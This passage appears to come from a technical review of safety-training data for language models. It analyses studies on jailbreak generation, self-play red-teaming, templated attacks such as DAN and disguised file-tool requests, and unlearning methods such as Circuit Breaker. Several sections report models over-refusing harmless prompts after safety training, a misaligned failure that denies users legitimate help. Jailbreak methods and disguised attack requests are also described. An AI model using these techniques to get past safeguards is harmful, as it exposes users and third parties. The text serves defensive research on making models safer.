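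Another remedy is to reward variety directly. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the attacker extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. The paper reports that none of its human participants could draw a reply with a toxicity score above 0.5, while its attacker drew many. But in one of the listed successes against Llama 2, the prompt asks whether a cat is a good friend. The model replied that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier scored the reply 0.987 for toxicity. An attacker that searches widely will also find the classifier's mistakes, and training on those would teach the target to avoid harmless answers.

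ReverseGen removes near-duplicate prompts instead. Over three rounds against Llama 2's chat version, the Llama 2 attacker's prompts became less similar to one another, but their novelty score relative to earlier prompts fell from 35.4 to 2.4. In the same tests, Li and colleagues found that the curiosity method had success rates of only 0.1% to 4.2%.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) bases its varied attacks on tactics that people have used. Its researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for prompts that had got past a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand, and GPT-4 then extracted about 105,000 examples of tactics from nearly 17,000 prompts. These examples clustered into roughly 5,700 distinct types. To create an attack, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using a few randomly chosen tactics. Two filters then discard rewrites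 that have lost the original purpose or become harmless.

The users behind these prompts combined an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt, compared with 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's crowdworker data. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the project had selected user prompts that worked. Still, it suggests that "human-written" attacks vary widely in effort, and that the main idea of a "model-written" attack may come from a person.

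To measure variety, *WildTeaming at Scale* gives each method 30 tries per request and averages its success at finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks:

$$\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

where $\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$ is the share of requests for which the method found at least $i$ distinct successful attacks. A method that always finds exactly one scores 20%. On Vicuna, AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from human-written ones, had an ordinary success rate of 89.3% but scored 19.4% here. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attack, scored 59.5%, and WildTeaming 88.1%.

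### Adding harmless look-alikes

The project used this method to build WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. Half the prompts are harmful requests, some stated plainly and others written as jailbreaks. The other half are harmless prompts that resemble them, such as a question about removing bacteria from raw fish or an innocent request in the elaborate style of a jailbreak. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote them as jailbreaks, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and the helpful answers. No model had to supply a harmful answer, because the training was plain supervised fine-tuning.

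The main experiment fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 ordinary examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak. Other runs left out parts of the safety data:

| Safety data | Jailbreaks that succeed | Jailbreak-style harmless prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
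| Plain prompts only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

When trained without harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, the model refused more than half of such prompts. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of an attack. Adding these look-alikes to the training data removed nearly all of this over-refusal and raised attack success by only 1.5 percentage points. On a separate set of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, adding them lowered attack success from 36.7% to 14.0%.

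XSTest barely detected the problem, with refusals rising only from 8.8% to 10.0%. Its prompts are short and plain, so a good score doesn't rule out severe over-refusal of longer or stranger prompts. This weakens any claim about generated jailbreaks that relies on XSTest alone. The jailbreak tests in the table are also limited because the same method generated both the training and the test prompts.

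*WildTeaming at Scale* also trained a model on older public safety data, including Anthropic's dialogues. Plain requests from HarmBench succeeded against this model 66.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on WildJailbreak. The paper suggests that the preferred answers in the older data were poor, which fits the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, so the result can't show whether human or generated prompts are better.

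### Self-play

In self-play, one model takes both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model rewrite plain requests from WildJailbreak as attacks and then answer them. Half of the requests were harmful and half were harmless look-alikes. The model reasoned privately in each role, and a classifier called WildGuard judged the outcome. Leaving aside a small term for correct formatting, the defender's reward was

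$$R_D = r_{\text{harm}}\,h + r_{\text{refusal}}\,f$$

where $h$ is $+1$ for a harmless answer and $-1$ for a harmful one. The term $f$ is $+1$ when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and $-1$ otherwise. The attacker received the opposite reward, plus a bonus for preserving the original request's intent. It could therefore win by provoking an unnecessary refusal as well as a harmful answer.

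Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game, in which unsafe answers score $-1$, refusals score 0 and other safe answers score at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would score $-1$. The defender could then do better by refusing everything. So at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy, every answer must be safe. The proof doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct, and a model that refuses everything would count as safe.

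The experiments compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions in the table also received SFT on ordinary conversations. People wrote the persona jailbreaks. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed: before / fixed set / self-play | Persona jailbreaks that succeed: fixed set / self-play | Harmless prompts answered: fixed set / self-play |
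|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% / 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% / 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% / 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% / 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 94.1% / 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% / 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 89.4% / 80.6% |

Self-play beat the fixed set on WildJailbreak for every model, but on the persona jailbreaks it made a real difference only for the model without safety training. It also led to more refusals of harmless prompts, clearly so for the model without safety training and slightly for the others. Without the ordinary SFT data, self-play did much better than the fixed set on persona jailbreaks for the Qwen models, but the models trained either way became much worse at ordinary conversation.

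The fixed set was also a weak baseline. The paper's appendix indicates that it contained only plain requests, while the self-play defender saw plain requests and jailbreaks in equal numbers. In the WildTeaming ablation, 57.5% of jailbreaks succeeded after training on plain prompts alone, compared with 1.7% after training on a fixed set that included jailbreaks. Self-play's lead could therefore come from training on jailbreaks, whether or not the attacker kept changing. A fairer test would train one defender against the live attacker and another on an equal number of jailbreaks from a frozen one. SEAS comes closest by comparing staged with all-at-once training, but a changing attacker produced the data for both.

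Self-play also reduced the success of attacks that adapt to the model. For the 14B Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and a multi-turn attack's fell from 76% to 66%. These figures compare self-play only with the original model, so they don't show how well the fixed set would have done.

The evidence that a changing defender improves the attacker is stronger. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because each one earned less reward as the defender learned to resist it. But self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so a changing defender wasn't enough by itself. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on the fixed set when neither used the ordinary SFT data.

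Three papers from 2026 change the design. *MAGIC* uses separate models for attack and defence, on the grounds that opposite goals pull a shared model's weights in conflicting directions. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* keeps a single model but stores cases where either role failed, and returns most often to those with low rewards and few previous attempts. This gives the model more than one chance to learn from a rare failure. *TriPlay-RL* trains the judge as a third role, because a fixed judge may become unreliable as the attacker and defender change.

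## Templated harms and stock refusals

An attack template is fixed text with a gap for a harmful request. The fixed text disguises the request with, for example, a role-play, a piece of Python code or a list of rules for an imaginary chatbot with no restrictions. Anyone with 100 harmful requests and 20 templates can produce 2,000 attack prompts in seconds. Refusals can also be templated, so that every harmful prompt gets the same sentence or one from a short list of set phrases.

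Templated prompts might teach a model to recognise only the templates it saw in training. With stock refusals, the model may instead learn to associate the refusal with anything the training prompts have in common, including their harmless parts.

### Egida: one request in twenty disguises

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested how much DPO with templated attacks can improve safety. Their dataset, Egida, starts from 2,949 dangerous requests in nine public collections, most of them machine-written. The team sorted these by hand into 27 safety topics and put each one into 18 existing jailbreak templates. A Qwen model then rewrote the requests in two more styles, as questions about the past and as technical reports. Together with the plain requests, these made 61,830 prompts.

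The rejected answers in the training pairs were harmful responses that each target model gave to the training prompts. The preferred answers came from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, which were given only the plain request and an instruction to respond as safely as possible. Every disguised version of a request shared the same safe answer. Three versions of a request for a forged doctor's note, in LaTeX, in Python and in the past tense, could therefore supply three different forged notes but only one refusal. Although the prompts were templated, the rejected answers were on-policy at the start of training.

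The training set covered six broad topics and 11 attack styles. The test set covered three other topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and nine other styles, including the two that had drawn the most harmful answers from the original models. One of these was DAN, short for "do anything now", which tells the model to play a chatbot without rules.

The targets were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), which had already been through safety training. Attack success on the unseen topics and styles fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the four models, most of this drop came from the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data. The largest main training runs cost about \$3 for a small model and \$20 for a large one.

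Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 pairs, the 8B Llama model was already safer than the 72B Qwen model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation for this in the developers' technical reports.

The study also varied the number of topics (1, 2, 4 or 6) and attack styles (1, 2, 4, 8 or 12). The 12 styles presumably include the plain request. Adding topics or styles lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly. Adding pairs had a stronger effect. This result is surprising and contradicts earlier work by the HarmBench team.

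One possible explanation is that these models already refused most of the plain requests and only had to learn to recognize disguised ones, and a few examples may be enough for that. But the unseen styles may not have been very new, since ReNeLLM, a published attack method, supplied templates for both training and testing. The test attacks were also fixed, so they could not adapt to the trained models as the attacker in SEAS did.

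Attack success varied little by topic but much more by style. The most effective style also differed between models, even within the same family, so templates that cover one model's weak spots may miss another's.

### The price in harmless requests

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a collection of about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, plus a harder subset of about 1,000. In the main experiments, three of the four models kept refusing at about the same rate as before. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, was the safest, and its refusal rate rose sharply after 2,000 pairs and passed 20% on both sets at close to 4,000 pairs.

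A second model refused too often when trained on larger sets. The team added requests from other sources, put them into the same templates and trained two of the models on up to 100,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hard ones. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed stable even with the largest set. These rates come from keyword matching, which can count an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" as a refusal even if the model goes on to help.

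The usual remedy is to mix harmless examples into the training data, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against it. They tried several proportions of general preference data, and every mixture left the models easier to attack than training on harmful data alone. However, they report only attack success for these mixtures, not over-refusal, which harmless data is mainly meant to limit. Their harmless data also consisted of general requests, not the harmless imitations of jailbreaks that had worked in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

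### One refusal for every tool attack

*MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) used one of the simplest possible refusal templates, a single fixed message. The study concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects language models to tools and data. An attack on such a system can be an ordinary-sounding request to read or change the wrong file.

Halloran started with about 34,000 entries from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A language model turned each entry into Linux commands, and filtering left 1,150 attacks that were feasible with one set of file tools. A model then wrote a friendly request for each attack. One request was for a quick look at some log files because they might contain "useful credential hints". Requests like this lack the alarming words that usually trigger a refusal.

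For each attack in the DPO data, the preferred answer was the fixed refusal and the rejected answer was the attack commands. For harmless requests, the preferred answer used the right tool and the rejected one used its opposite, such as writing a file instead of reading it. The training set had 4,410 pairs.

Halloran then sampled ten answers to each of 115 unseen attacks and counted a strict refusal only if all ten refused. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest strict refusal rate both before training (23.8%) and after DPO (34%). The measure is demanding, since a model that refused each attempt independently 90% of the time would score only 35%. Halloran argues that this is justified because a single successful attack can give an attacker access to the user's computer.

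The smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved very little. Training one of them for 90 passes through the data instead of 15 made no significant difference. Every model still accepted nearly all of the 171 harmless test requests. That is reassuring about ordinary tool use, but the requests came from the same collection as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about over-refusal elsewhere.

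The training examples were much more useful when they were included in the prompt. Halloran's other method, RAG-Pref, finds stored attacks and harmless examples related to the user's request and adds them to the prompt. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's strict refusal rate to 73.4% without extra training, and to 79.8% when combined with DPO. Both methods used the same data, so the data must have contained enough information to identify most of the attacks, but DPO alone didn't make good use of it.

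The rejected answers may be part of the reason. They were command sequences from Halloran's pipeline, but the models often complied in ordinary conversational language. After DPO, a small Llama model still replied to the request about log files by saying it would be happy to help. Making a command sequence less likely may do little to prevent that reply, especially if the model was already unlikely to write the sequence. Halloran did not test this explanation or compare the fixed refusal with more varied ones, so the rejected answers, the fixed refusal, or both could be responsible.

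### RED QUEEN and the human-collected pairs

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) made templates out of whole conversations. The user claims to want to stop a crime that someone else is planning, then asks the model what the plan might look like, supposedly to compare it with the real one. Llama 3.1 70B helped create 40 versions of this story, with the user as, for example, a detective, a priest or a friend of the would-be criminal. Combining them with 1,400 harmful actions produced 56,000 attacks. The most effective version of the template, with three turns, succeeded 87.6% of the time against GPT-4o.

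For training, Jiang and colleagues took 20 successful attacks for each combination of the 40 stories and 14 categories of harm, which made 11,200 pairs. The rejected answers were harmful plans from Llama 3.1 70B. The preferred answers were refusals from Llama 3.1 405B, which they prompted to explain why the action was illegal and to take the user's supposed job or relationship into account. These refusals were much more specific than a stock phrase.

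They trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 with DPO. For the 70B model, they also tried adding 11,512 pairs from Anthropic's human-collected data.

| Target model | Attack success before training | After the generated pairs | After generated and human pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 1.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.2% | 0.1% | not tested |

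The rejected answers were on-policy only for the 70B model, but the other two sizes improved just as dramatically. At least on this test, harmful answers from another model in the same family were good enough to use as negative examples.

Jiang and colleagues never trained a model on the human pairs alone, so the poor result in the last column doesn't show how human data performs by itself. They suggest that the mixture failed because crowdworkers each used their own idea of harm and because the two datasets had different goals. Another possible explanation is that some of the preferred answers were harmful. If such answers are as common here as in the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, about 5,000 of the added pairs trained the model towards a harmful answer.

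The test also favoured the generated pairs. Its 5,539 attacks were about a tenth of the original attack data, so they used the same kind of story as the training set. Egida's training and test sets use different attack styles, so its smaller improvements are better evidence of how a model would handle new attacks.

Jiang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, changed by at most two points. Neither test is designed to measure whether the model still helps someone who really wants to report a friend's dangerous plan.

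### How harmless phrases become refusal triggers

Researchers had linked larger amounts of safety data to over-refusal well before these studies. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three small models on each mixture. The harmful questions came from Anthropic's attack dialogues. GPT-3.5 turned them into instructions and wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals.

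Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples made their models substantially safer with little effect on standard measures of ability. With too many, the models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. They used plain SFT, so imitating refusals can cause this kind of over-refusal without a negative gradient.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that harmful training prompts usually contain plenty of harmless material. A request for help creating a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". If the answer is always a refusal, the model can learn to associate these phrases with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

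They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then paraphrased these prompts at three levels, each further from the original. In this example, the furthest version was a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

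The training loss balances refusals against helpful answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \sum_{(x,y) \in D_h} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{(x,y) \in D_b} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $D_h$ contains harmful prompts with refusals, $D_b$ contains harmless prompts with helpful answers, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the refusals. With $\alpha = 1$, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 100% of the close harmless rewrites and 96.4% of the most distant paraphrases. That mostly shows that a model trained only to refuse will refuse nearly everything, so the results at $\alpha = 0.2$ are more informative. At that setting, the model refused 71.4% of the close rewrites and 45.4% of the most distant paraphrases, compared with 3.6% and 2.0% before training. Over-refusal was worst for the harmless prompts that most resembled the harmful training prompts.

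This suggests using the rewritten prompts as harmless training examples. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, the public dataset Bianchi and colleagues also used. The table shows the results of SFT on the uncensored Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
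| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hard harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples did far better on harmless requests, with a modest loss of safety, but the model still refused more than half of the look-alikes. None of the results in this table support Xue and colleagues' claim that their method brings refusals below the starting level. Reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, with a larger loss of safety. Matched examples cut refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts from 67% to 18%, but the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that succeeded rose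 from 8.2% to 25.3%.

The general examples performed suspiciously badly. The model refused 96% of school maths problems even after training on thousands of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Bianchi and colleagues saw no such general loss of helpfulness when they mixed refusals into 20,000 instructions from the same source. The way Xue and colleagues weighted or sampled the two datasets may have made their method look better by comparison than it should.

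Another of their experiments avoids this problem by comparing different versions of the matched prompts. When they trained on looser paraphrases, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% at the second level and 60.3% at the third. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. This is better evidence that harmless examples work best when they closely resemble the harmful ones. All these rates rely on refusal keywords, so they don't show whether the answers were useful or harmful.

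Templated attacks should make it easy to match harmful prompts with harmless ones, because the same template can hold either kind of request. Egida could have included ordinary questions in its jailbreak templates, paired with helpful answers. The Egida experiments with general preference data don't show whether this would have reduced over-refusal without much loss of safety.

### Choosing the jailbreaks and keeping the refusals

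The choice of prompts matters more when the number of refusals has to stay small. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak reduced attack success from 19–38% to 1–2.5%, and that 700 selected examples achieved comparable safety. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) selects the prompts that most often draw harmful answers from the target model, but it also uses a different source of preferred answers, pairing these prompts with safe answers that the target itself wrote.

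Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, kept the refusals templated and changed only how they chose the attacks. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 published attacks and ran them through Mistral 7B, a model with weak safety training. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the last token of each prompt, in one middle layer. Many prompts that looked very different to a human reader produced similar activations, so including several of them could waste space in a small training set.

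They compressed each set of activations to a point $z_i$ with 25 coordinates and chose prompts one at a time by the rule

$$i_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\; \min_{j \in S}\; \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

where $S$ is the set of prompts chosen so far. In words, the next prompt is the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set. This favours attacks that the model represents differently, whatever they look like on the page.

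Each harmful prompt received one of 20 stock refusals at random, such as "I can't assist with that." The training sets contained two harmless examples for every harmful one. Kang and colleagues then counted explicit refusals on two sets of 2,000 attack prompts, one from WildJailbreak and one that combined several known jailbreak tactics in each prompt.

| Jailbreak prompts in training | WildJailbreak refusals: selected / random | Combined-tactic refusals: selected / random |
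|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 / 125 | 174 / 169 |
| 60 | 388 / 376 | 382 / 363 |
| 70 | 402 / 379 | 540 / 515 |
| 80 | 437 / 402 | 690 / 660 |
| 90 | 452 / 437 | 824 / 795 |
| 100 | 498 / 461 | 940 / 905 |

Selected prompts beat random ones in all 12 comparisons, but by at most 37 refusals out of 2,000. Adding prompts made a much larger difference. On WildJailbreak, 80 selected prompts did exactly as well as 90 random ones. Even the best model explicitly refused only about a quarter of the WildJailbreak attacks and just under half of the combined-tactic ones. Both tests contained only attacks, so they didn't measure whether the selected prompts also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

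## Harmful answers written by an uncensored model

Kang and colleagues trained on jailbreak prompts and used no harmful answers. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang and colleagues instead had the model unlearn harmful answers and left jailbreak prompts out of training. They reasoned that jailbreak prompts vary widely but aim for similar answers. They wanted to know whether a model that unlearns instructions for theft also becomes less likely to explain how to build a bomb. They call this spread the ripple effect.

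Zhang and colleagues built a small training set from HarmBench's 200 standard requests, drawing 100 at random and keeping the other 100 for testing. An uncensored Llama 3 8B wrote the harmful answers, and GPT-4o wrote refusals with reasons. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and resampled the bad ones, then added 1,000 ordinary conversations to keep the models generally useful.

### Six ways to use the same data

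They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in six ways, always with the ordinary conversations mixed in:

- **SFT** imitates GPT-4o's refusals and ignores the harmful answers.
- **DPO with a large $\beta$** prefers the refusal to the harmful answer, but stops pushing once the gap between them is fairly modest.
- **DPO with a small $\beta$** uses the same pairs and keeps pushing until the gap is very wide.
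- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the model's hidden states (its activations at a given layer) whenever it processes a harmful answer.
- **Circuit Breaker** turns those hidden states away from their original direction.
- **Safe Unlearning** applies an NPO-style loss to the harmful answers and adds SFT on the refusals.

If $h$ is the original hidden state at some token of a harmful answer and $h'$ is the state after training, the losses for RMU and Circuit Breaker are

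$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h' - c\,u \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

where $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so Circuit Breaker stops pushing once the new state is at right angles to the old one. On ordinary text, both methods penalise any change in the hidden states.

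Neither loss contains a refusal, so if these methods make a model safer, the improvement must come from the harmful answers and how training used them, not from imitating GPT-4o.

### Results on unseen requests

The tests used the plain requests, ten hand-written jailbreak templates and several stronger attacks, including AutoDAN, PAIR, GCG and prefilling. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

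The table shows attack success on the 100 unseen requests, with Llama 3.1 first and Mistral second. The last column is the perplexity of the uncensored model's answers to these requests.

| Training | Ten templates | AutoDAN | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 67.8% / 74.2% | 91% / 94% | 80% / 73% | 87% / 92% | 1.71 / 1.84 |
| SFT | 54.3% / 27.3% | 78% / 77% | 69% / 65% | 88% / 85% | 1.74 / 1.96 |
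| DPO, large $\beta$ | 24.1% / 7.7% | 42% / 19% | 48% / 41% | 12% / 0% | 2.2 / 39.9 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.2% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% | 14% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 855,000 / 16.7 million |
| RMU | 0.5% / 14.6% | 11% / 18% | 9% / 52% | 0% / 3% | 33,700 / 4,580 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.9% / 7.4% | 4% / 8% | 7% / 19% | 0% / 0% | 1.76 million / 21,500 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% / 1.7% | 1% / 4% | 15% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 589,000 / 763,000 |

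On Llama 3.1, AutoDAN succeeded 78% of the time after SFT and 1% after Safe Unlearning. Both methods used the same requests, refusals and conversations for training. The main difference was that Safe Unlearning added a loss on the harmful answers, so these negative examples probably account for most of the gap.

The effect also carried over almost completely to new requests. After Safe Unlearning, AutoDAN succeeded against Llama 3.1 on 3% of the training requests and 1% of the unseen ones, while PAIR succeeded on 14% and 15%. PAIR succeeded against Mistral somewhat more often on unseen requests (26%) than on training requests (17%). Each percentage point represents one request, so small differences mean little.

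In the two DPO settings, which used the same data, AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 was 42% with one value of $\beta$ and 0% with the other. Comparing sources of harmful answers across studies is therefore risky if the studies also use different settings, because the settings alone could explain a large difference in safety.

With Llama 3.1, DPO with a large $\beta$ cut compliance with plain requests from 25% to zero, while the average perplexity of the harmful answers rose only from 1.71 to 2.2. For a 200-token answer, that rise makes the whole text roughly $10^{22}$ times less likely, and most of the drop could be in a handful of tokens. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO and NPO mainly changed a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, which fits this explanation.

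Safe Unlearning also worked on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, cutting GCG's success rate on unseen requests from 53–65% to 1–5%. It needed both the refusals and the ordinary conversations, though. Without the refusals, the models answered harmful requests with strings such as "useruseruser". Without the conversations, Llama 3.1's score on MTBench, a ten-point test of conversation quality, fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

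### The cost in harmless requests

Some of these methods made the models refuse far more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts:

| Training | Llama 3.1 refuses | Mistral refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| SFT | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 8.8% | 17.6% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| RMU | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 29.6% | 7.2% |

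Safe Unlearning looks like a poor trade-off between safety and over-refusal on Llama 3.1 and a good one on Mistral, although it used the same harmful answers for both. The cause of this difference is unclear, but the negative examples didn't determine over-refusal by themselves. On Llama 3.1, Circuit Breaker made the harmful answers even less likely than Safe Unlearning did and barely increased refusals.

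A different weakness of Circuit Breaker is that, under attack, it often makes the model produce fragments of nonsense, whereas Safe Unlearning produces a fluent refusal. A safety judge will count both as safe. If a model also responded to a harmless request with nonsense, a count of refusals might miss it.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models had lost useful knowledge along with the harmful kind. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned answers. The answer about card skimmers, for example, led to a question about how cash machines work. After Safe Unlearning, Llama 3.1 gave useful answers to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%.

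Llama 3.1 nevertheless refused 29.6% of XSTest, whose prompts borrow the vocabulary of dangerous requests, while a question about cash machines doesn't sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 probably kept the knowledge and became more sensitive to wording, which resembles the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous to the training data, as the original Circuit Breaker project did. Matched harmless prompts had a similar benefit in *WildTeaming at Scale*.

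### Why theft might affect bomb-making

The proposed explanation is that harmful answers resemble one another inside the model, so making some of them less likely makes the others less likely too. Zhang and colleagues plotted the last-layer hidden states of untrained Llama 3.1 and Mistral in two dimensions. Plain harmful requests clustered together, but adding a jailbreak template moved them away from that cluster, which could be why SFT on plain requests does little against jailbreaks. The harmful answers formed a separate cluster from harmless answers to harmless questions.

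A plot like this is weak evidence at best, because harmful and harmless answers also differ in subject and tone, and either difference could produce separate clusters.

The probabilities of individual words are more informative. Training against some harmful answers made others less likely partly because different crimes share steps. A training answer about buying a gun illegally and a test answer about getting a bomb through airport security both mentioned a fake ID, and the probability of that step in the test answer fell from 0.15 to less than one in a million. But phrases that never appeared in training also became less likely. In a test answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004.

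Stock openings also became less likely in Llama 3.1's answers, but only after harmful requests. In an answer about sabotaging a laboratory, the probability of a word in the opening phrase "Here are some ways" fell from 0.23 to about one in 60 billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of "Here" hardly changed, from 0.934 to 0.928.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested the idea of shared machinery more directly, by deleting weights. They had jailbroken versions of several models write harmful answers, then scored each weight $w$ by

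$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. They spared weights that mattered for ordinary instructions and deleted the most harmful of the rest, which came to about 0.0005–0.001% of the model.

Harmful compliance dropped sharply, even when the models could no longer refuse. Targeting weights found using only malware answers also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially, but hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions. This is good evidence that different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights, so unlearning one kind could also reduce others.

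It doesn't fully explain Zhang and colleagues' results, though. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation between harmful and useful weights once its ability to refuse was gone. In snapshots from the training of OLMo 3 7B, the separation appeared beyond refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. Yet Safe Unlearning worked nearly as well on Mistral as on Llama 3.1. Shared phrases and openings may account for more of its effect on Mistral.

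Orgad and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that "unlearning" is the right word. After the deletions, the models had mostly lost the ability to produce harmful answers, but much of the underlying knowledge remained. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply. The models also refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about financial advice.

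How far the effect spreads can be measured for Circuit Breaker. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, took 159 harmful requests with their answers and altered them by random capitalisation or translation into five languages. For each one they compared how far training had moved the hidden states of the altered and original versions:

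$$\text{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a}\ \frac{d(h'_{a}, h_{a})}{d(h'_{i}, h_{i})}$$

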